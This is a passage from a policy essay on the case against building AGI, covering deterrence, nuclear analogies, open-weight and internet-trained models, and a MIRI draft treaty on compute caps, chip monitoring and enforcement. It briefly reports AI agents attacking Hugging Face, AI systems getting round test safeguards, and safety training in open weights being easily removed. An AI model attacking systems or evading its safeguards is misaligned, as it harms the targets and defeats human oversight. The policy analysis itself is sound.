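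Poor visibility could lead a country to attack over a false alarm or miss a real breakthrough. AI Frontiers describes a case in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a superintelligence project, and attacks. If each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence, it has a reason to strike first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence also requires a level of progress that others can detect and stop before it leads to superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that automated research might then reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

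The objection that seems hardest to answer comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country can save its cities by not launching its missiles, but if it decides not to build superintelligence it gives up its project, which is about all it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against attack is expensive and slows it down, and that a country that kept going would face worse than sabotage. That may be true, but then the deterrent is the threat of war, and it is doubtful whether a government would risk nuclear war over a data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence because it slows both sides, accepts that the situation would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew so secure that only missiles could stop them.

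Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that countries that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy, so it is better to agree on warnings and inspections beforehand. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years until countries can verify each other's restraint. Others at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself harder to hurt, so that it could survive if a rival develops AGI first. This approach makes sense against a hostile country with advanced AI, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

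### Which inferences hold

The comparison with nuclear weapons can do harm if it encourages countries to race. American politicians of both parties already liken the contest with China to the one with the Soviet Union, according to AI Frontiers, and anyone who thinks of AGI as the next atomic bomb may conclude that their country must have it first. Goertzel criticizes OpenAI's call for American leadership on these grounds, saying it "simply picks a side in an arms race". The Manhattan Project is a warning because it began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany didn't have one. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

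The comparison supports controlling the scarce input early. Export controls on chips have held China back despite smuggling and rented data centres, much as controls on nuclear equipment delayed some countries despite A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. But the comparison gives no reason to expect such controls to work indefinitely, since the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling.

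The nuclear precedent gives weaker support for expecting the leading countries to restrain themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it. A halt to AGI would have to bind the United States and China from the start, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan, which failed. A halt has one advantage over that plan, because leaders might fear that their own AGI would act against them, while Stalin had no reason to fear this of his own bomb.

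The nuclear record also does not show that partial success would be enough for AI. Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is an achievement because the world has so far survived nine. But if the critics are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that kept the number of builders down to nine would have failed.

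## Open and crowdsourced development of AI

If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, the critics have to worry about anyone who might become able to build one. So far that means a few companies with enormous data centres. The critics' third premise is that this ability will spread. It could spread in four ways, which people often confuse. Researchers publish their methods and code. Companies release finished models that anyone can download. Volunteers pool their computers over the internet to train a model together. And costs fall, so small teams can afford work that once required a large company.

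### Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Leo Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government closes the physics departments, the banned physicists try to guess the reason, and some guess right. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries after a few cities are destroyed, and they use informants and police raids to enforce the ban.

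Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but if even one person in a million did, that would be 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

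A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilisation if one successful attempt would do enough damage. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. But if the same five could spend the year making a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The critics think superintelligence is like the germ, because a single success could be catastrophic.

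The problem is also worse with AI than with Bostrom's bombs. His bombers want to destroy something, but a developer could lose control of an AGI while trying to cure a disease or make money. The dangerous people would then include everyone who could build an AGI and underestimated the risk, which could be a large share of those able to build one.

Bostrom's remedy for the worst cases is constant surveillance of the whole world. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that more governance has well-known drawbacks as well as benefits. He argues that anyone looking for new reasons to want more of it should look equally hard for new dangers in it.

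### When unsafe AGI is easier to build

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes a similar scenario for AI, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thinks this is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on compute, if individuals quickly get access to more compute, and if organisations can't keep their software secret. She took this scenario seriously because large organisations had made most of the advances, but smaller teams had soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. In another version, somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe AGIs that soon follow.

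The number of developers can matter even if each one is fairly careful. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If all 20 developers use the same method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance of at least one disaster is only 5%. The truth is probably between this case and one where developers fail independently. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared flaw makes everyone fail, and that otherwise each developer independently has about a 1% chance of failing. Each developer's total risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 22%.

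Developers who start from the same downloadable model share its flaws, so their risks of losing control are far from independent. The risks of deliberate misuse are closer to independent, because each user decides separately whether to attack someone. The average risk per developer can also be misleading. If 19 developers each had a risk of 0.1% and one reckless developer had a risk of 50%, the total risk would be about 51%, nearly all of it from the reckless one. Competition could raise the total further by tempting the careful developers to skip tests.

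### Published research and code

Once a method is published, other teams can use it without having to discover it themselves. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a way to train a model on computers with slow connections between them. The start-up Prime Intellect used it to train a model over the internet, and others have since developed versions that send much less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) drew on more than 100 papers to review the field. Nobody can withdraw this knowledge, and one team that insists on publishing can make it pointless for the others to keep their results secret, as Szilard found with Joliot's group in 1939.

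But a team also needs compute to use what it reads. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading developer. Instead, the best models have needed huge training runs, so Bergal's condition about software is at most partly met today. That condition would matter much more if Goertzel is right that AGI could run on ordinary computers. An agreement not to build AGI might therefore have to limit some publications as well as chips.

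### Downloadable models a few months behind

An open-weight model gives people the result of a training run that somebody else paid for. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Estimates of how far such models lag behind the closed frontier range from about three to ten months. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests that public tests understate the lag. All these figures count from a closed model's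 release, so they leave out any time the company spends using it privately first.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the results with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, at an estimated $46 a run instead of $85. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests may exaggerate what the models could do to a well-protected company.

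The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and about six months behind overall. Closed models got much better at hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its results whether open models would keep up. By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

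### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. These safeguards depend on controlling access to the model, so they don't work once someone else has a copy of the weights.

After a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards left are those it trained into the model, such as refusing to help with crimes. These safeguards are in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can change them with more training. AISI says this training is often easy to reverse, and safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models. It thinks a combination of measures could reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

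Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. People can share copies and run them where nobody is watching. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can publish a safer version, but criminals have no reason to switch to it. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

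### Training over the internet

If thousands of volunteers tried to build an AGI on their home computers, the main obstacle would be communication between the machines. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and combine their corrections to the model after every step. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion weights, one such exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

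Developers get round this by communicating less often and sending less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest completed run that anyone could join. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps and then worked out how the weights had changed. Of every 4,096 changes, the participant sent only the 64 largest, each rounded to two bits. The participant added the rest to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This compression cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146.

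An open project also has to deal with cheats and saboteurs. A checking program tested whether each contribution improved the model's text predictions. It penalised participants whose contribution helped more with random text than with the text they were supposed to use, because this suggested they had copied someone else's work.

The finished model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text. It roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per weight per fragment, implies that training took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, and less than a tenth of its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. According to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*, training used about 160 chips, compared with tens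 or hundreds of thousands for frontier models.

The participants weren't hobbyists either. Each needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model between participants, so that each needs only one older chip at about $1.25 an hour. It trained a model with 100 billion weights this way for two days, then stopped because of the cost. The model had been trained on only a thousandth as much text as Covenant's. Another company, 0G, says it has trained a model with 107 billion weights, so Covenant's run is not the largest by every measure.

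Projects that use home equipment are much smaller. Pluralis says it trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a model designed for volunteers to train, has fewer than 0.7 billion weights.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs spread over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model like GPT-4 in about 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could have trained a frontier model of 2025. Epoch AI thinks internet training is unlikely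 to reach the frontier this decade. It also thinks such training limits what regulators can achieve by watching only large data centres.

A project that recruits strangers is also hard to hide. Covenant's participants exchanged their work through one company's storage, Cloudflare's, so a government could probably have disrupted the run, although the organisers might have moved it elsewhere. For now, a crowd building AGI together is much further off than many people separately modifying a model that one company has released.

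### What falling costs would change

Falling costs could eventually bring AGI within reach of small teams even if nobody released any model weights. If the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls threefold each year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $37 million in three years and $1 million in a little over six. Nobody knows what the first AGI will cost, but if it costs $100 billion, the price would take about ten and a half years to fall to $1 million at the same rate.

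The first developer also pays for failed experiments that later ones can avoid. But a small team still needs skilled people and data, which may not get cheaper as quickly as compute. AI could reduce the need for skilled people. Clark describes a test in which AI agents have one chip and ten hours to train a small model to do better at a chosen task. The best agent's models scored 23.2% by March 2026, up from 9.9% for an agent released the previous September. Models that human teams had trained from the same starting points scored 51.1%.

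Running a trained model is already cheap. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. Many more people can therefore use powerful AI, but this doesn't enable them to train the next frontier model.

Falling costs are the hardest part of premise 3 to answer. Small teams may never catch up with the leading companies, which can use the same savings to build better systems. But if a certain level of AI is dangerous in itself, small teams only have to reach that level. The leaders' advantage then gives the world time to prepare, and the preparations have to work by the time small teams get there.

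### The case for open models

On July 24, 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but argue that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because they can be stolen or misused and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure. Many signatories would profit from cheap, widely used AI, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

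The argument about outside scrutiny is a good one. For example, the test for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 was possible only because its developers had published the weights. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research. However, the signatories' comparison with open-source software is only partly apt, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on American frontier models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because criminals can change their tactics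 within a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI's evidence supports him: GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could respond by delivering fixes faster, but there may be no quick defence against an engineered biological virus.

Alexander is neutral about open weights, although he expects governments to ban them eventually. He thinks the danger of an open model taking over is limited because closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models were aligned, they could warn people and help them prepare. This argument works only if somebody has aligned the closed models, which he says nobody yet knows how to do, and if six months is enough time to prepare.

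He worries more about criminals and terrorists, but he would still rather wait than spend political capital on a ban now. He argues that people hate preparing for disasters and overreact after them. Most known bioterrorist attacks killed nobody, and AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He therefore expects a small disaster to prompt a ban before a large one can happen. He admits that AI might improve so quickly that no terrorist attacks between those two stages. He rejects waiting in the case of superintelligence, because a clever adversary would give no warning.

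The weak point in Alexander's argument is that a ban on new releases can't recall models that are already out. Waiting for a small disaster before imposing a ban is safe only if none of the models released by then can be used to cause a large one. Someone may also find better ways to use an old model after the ban.

Alexander's strongest reason for patience is that open weights could help prevent a concentration of power. He writes that they could make the difference between being "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". If a few companies or governments controlled all advanced AI, they could do great harm with it even if it obeyed them perfectly. The same objection applies to some proposals to make AGI safe by putting one trusted project in charge, since everyone else would depend on that project.

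### A network that nobody owns

Goertzel agrees with the critics that releasing the weights of ordinary models is dangerous, because anyone can download a model and remove its safety training. He wants to build AGI as a network spread across many owners' computers, with a shared body of knowledge that it constantly updates. Someone could copy the code, but the copy would lack the rest of the network and would fall further behind as more people joined the original. His system, Hyperon, would also do much of its reasoning in explicit logical steps that people could inspect.

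He lists seven questions that determine whether open or closed development is safer:

- Does AGI need giant data centres?
- Can people see what it is doing?
- How suddenly does it improve?
- Can someone run off with a copy?
- Does a large network stay ahead of a small one?
- Does AI help attackers or defenders more?
- Are the people in charge both well-meaning and competent?

This framing is better than asking whether openness is good or bad. For today's models, the answers mostly count against releasing the weights, because a copied model works well on its own and nobody can read its reasoning from the weights.

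Goertzel's answers for Hyperon are predictions about a system that hasn't reached AGI. He admits that a group with a much weaker AI might need only a brief advantage in one field, such as biology, to cause a catastrophe. A state might rebuild enough of the network for itself, and rich participants might take control of the original. He is working on technical and political remedies, but says he hasn't proved that they work.

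His design also makes it harder to correct a mistake. He considers it an advantage that no company or government could control the network. But if the network turned out to have dangerous goals, its participants would have to notice, agree to stop it and then do so, even though some of them would probably be making money from it. A company that discovered the same problem in a closed model could at least try to switch the model off.

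## An international agreement not to build, and how it would be checked

The fourth premise of the case against AGI is that refraining from building it is possible. As the ability to build AGI spreads, one company or country achieves less by refraining alone, so the critics want an agreement that covers everyone who could build it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. They offer it as an example and admit that governments lack the will to adopt it, but they think it would have worked technically if governments had adopted it then.

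### Who joins first, and what nobody may train

The United States and China would start the agreement, because they lead in AI and have the influence to bring in other countries. They would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues model the council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though that board has 35 members and can outvote any one of them. Their plan for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, also follows nuclear practice. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

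The draft sorts new training runs by how much compute they use:

- Above $10^{24}$ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Below $10^{22}$, anyone may train without permission.

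People could go on using models that already exist, but nobody could give one more than $10^{23}$ operations of further training.

The ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, and Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A number is easier to enforce than a vague description, but a fixed compute limit, unlike a fixed limit on explosive yield, allows more capable models each year because training methods improve.

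### Finding the chips and watching what they do

A ceiling on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and move them to monitored sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their long-range nuclear weapons were.

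Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could buy chips from one another, but countries outside the agreement couldn't buy any. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. They concede that chips are harder to monitor, because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside.

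Once the chips are in place, inspectors have to determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They could live on site, install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspectors could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training because it usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

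Slow cables are a weaker safeguard than they seemed in 2025, because projects such as Covenant-72B have since trained large models over the internet. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at these sites.

### Which research the draft bans

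Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods that spread a training run across many unmonitored sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

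The nuclear precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Nobody knows whether the American Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

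Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations likely to break the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In the 1990s, an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

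### Catching and punishing cheats

The United States and China would each use their own satellites and spies to check the other, and both would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these a year and let inspectors in within 24 hours of a request.

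The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them much easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. Scher and colleagues require consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 members and lets a majority approve an inspection. That stops either country from blocking an inspection alone, but both may be unwilling to give up a veto. Under the November draft, a veto would at least warn the other side that something might be wrong.

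A suspected country would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

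A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The NPT requires three months' notice but no surrender of equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for this part.

### A shorter treaty and a looser one

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations two years earlier, with regulation starting at $10^{21}$ and a review at least once a year. Miotti's treaty is much shorter and leaves most of the inspection to an agency that members would negotiate later. It also bans possessing or using any system above the ceiling, which would have outlawed GPT-4 when it was already on sale. Scher and colleagues avoid this by letting existing models keep running.

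Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much training compute, $10^{27}$ operations, and would limit a running model to $10^{20}$ operations a second. These caps are mainly meant to stop superintelligence. To stop AGI, he would use the law to discourage systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that only plays Go can be superhuman without being dangerous. A company that built a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody had been careless, and its executives could face criminal charges.

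Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Its reply to a signal could also show roughly where it was, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

Aguirre's approach would rule out far fewer useful AI systems than MIRI's, but the line it draws around AGI is easy to cross. He admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. As with Bengio's predictor, a short program could turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. Liability also can't deter a disaster if nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. He accepts that preventing large-scale harm will eventually require regulation, but wants liability in the meantime because governments could introduce it faster.

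### Better methods and hidden chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI falls threefold each year, or 81-fold over four years. Sixteen H100s currently need two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. At that rate, four years from now they could produce an equally good model in nine days without inspectors knowing. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly, as the transformer did by a factor of about seven.

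The technical body could respond by lowering the limits immediately, without the council's approval, for up to 30 days. But limits that keep falling would eventually apply to home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. The agreement can therefore last for decades only if the research ban works. The ban is the weakest part of the agreement, because a few people with ordinary computers and a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want legal, paid work, so a ban would greatly slow progress even if some people broke it. That seems right, but slower progress would only postpone the problem.

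Another gap is that the draft lets people keep using existing models, because in August 2025 these didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so a model that is legal to run might be able to do some of the banned research. Inspectors would then have to check what people ask models to do, which is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that verification would get harder the longer governments waited.

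Hidden data centres are a more manageable problem. The table shows how long a secret site of each size would need to reach the draft's ceiling and to match the training of Grok 4, along with the draft's estimate of when authorities would have found it.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Time to match Grok 4 | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Day 1 |
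| 10,000 | 1 day | 1.6 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. Inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use as much electricity as a large data centre and could hide one. The researchers are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in 12 days but would take 16 years to match a frontier model from 2025, so the low ceiling leaves a good safety margin as long as methods don't improve much.

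The margin would be smaller if a government ran many hidden sites together. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Their timetable also doesn't fit their treaty, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while the smallest of these clusters would take about two years to find.

### Enforcement by force

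In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought it was worth running some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. Many readers took this as a call for violence. He replied that he meant governments enforcing a treaty and that he opposed attacks by individuals.

The obvious objection to bombing a data centre is that the country it is in might have nuclear weapons. No government has ever bombed a nuclear-armed state to enforce an arms control agreement. The evidence of a violation could also be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have, and working out what a data centre is computing is harder than looking inside a chemical plant.

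Strikes may not achieve their purpose. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But that attack left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's uranium than before. Bombing a data centre could create a similar problem, because someone might already have copied the model's weights.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that force would rarely be necessary. They argue that a government that understood the danger would not build a superintelligence, just as it would not start a nuclear war, and that a clear threat would deter one that didn't understand. They concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95% chance of making it rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are far worse.

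Many experts think the odds are about that good, or better. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything, and the rest put it lower. A leader who accepted the majority's estimate might take the gamble that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The agreement would then have to depend much more on the threat of force than they expect.

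Force is least useful between the United States and China, since neither could safely bomb the other. Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives. Each country could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or all new chips could require a licence that several countries have to renew. The United States and China could also put important data centres in third countries. These ideas are more promising than airstrikes, but secure versions of the chip controls might take two to five years to develop, and China would have to trust the United States not to switch off its data centres during a trade dispute.

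The plan to gather chips in known places also raises a worry from 1946, that inspectors would identify targets for bombers. Scher and colleagues present easy targeting as an advantage because it makes cheating less attractive.

### Whether AGI is inevitable

Aguirre argues that AGI is "far from inevitable", in reply to people who think an agreement is pointless because somebody will build AGI anyway. Building it takes enormous and deliberate effort by a few organisations, so in one sense it is easy not to do. He gives the example of genetically engineered soldiers, which are probably possible but no army has developed. He admits that armies chose not to develop them, and that the record of stopping great powers from getting something they badly want "isn't great".

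Few people badly wanted most of the other technologies that governments have restrained. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. No army had come to depend on them, and armies had plenty of other weapons. Biological weapons had more military appeal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly ran a huge programme for almost 20 years.

Commercial demand can defeat controls too. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, a policy Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling research. The precedent is discouraging. A programmer released a free encryption program in 1991, and it spread around the world. Businesses also needed encryption to sell online, and the government eventually relaxed the rules.

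The best example of countries agreeing to give up something profitable is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It succeeded largely because companies could make substitutes for the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Aguirre hopes that controllable "Tool AI" could be a substitute for AGI and provide almost everything people want from it, though he accepts that some cures would come later without AGI. That may be true for a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis, but an investor who wants to replace a hospital's whole staff would find a tool that still needs staff a poor substitute.

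Scientists have delayed a technology before, so AGI isn't inevitable. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The work resumed and became the basis of a large industry. Many critics of AGI want a similar pause, but the biologists needed months to agree on precautions, and alignment could take decades. No government or group of scientists has held back a technology with anything like AI's combined commercial and military appeal for that long.

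### The politics of a ban

Support for a ban has grown quickly, though mostly among people who can't impose one. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't commit any government to act, but its signatories come from across American politics and include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

In September 2026 the subject reached the United Nations. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published, in response to AI systems that had recently got round the safeguards in their tests. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN-backed institution. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic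 and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

These leaders wanted controls on frontier AI that were much less restrictive than a ban. In his response, Aguirre asked governments to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

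Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety when they met in Washington that week (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But on 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that fears of AI resembled other "hoaxes". He also opposed working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). By early October he had instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump again opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety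 Coordination*, 2026).

Trump's reasoning resembles an older argument that arms control works only between near-equals, because a country that is ahead has no reason to stop. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States was the only country with the bomb. Washington and Moscow first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. But the NPT is an agreement between very unequal countries, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States. Japan accepted this for over a decade before it pulled out.

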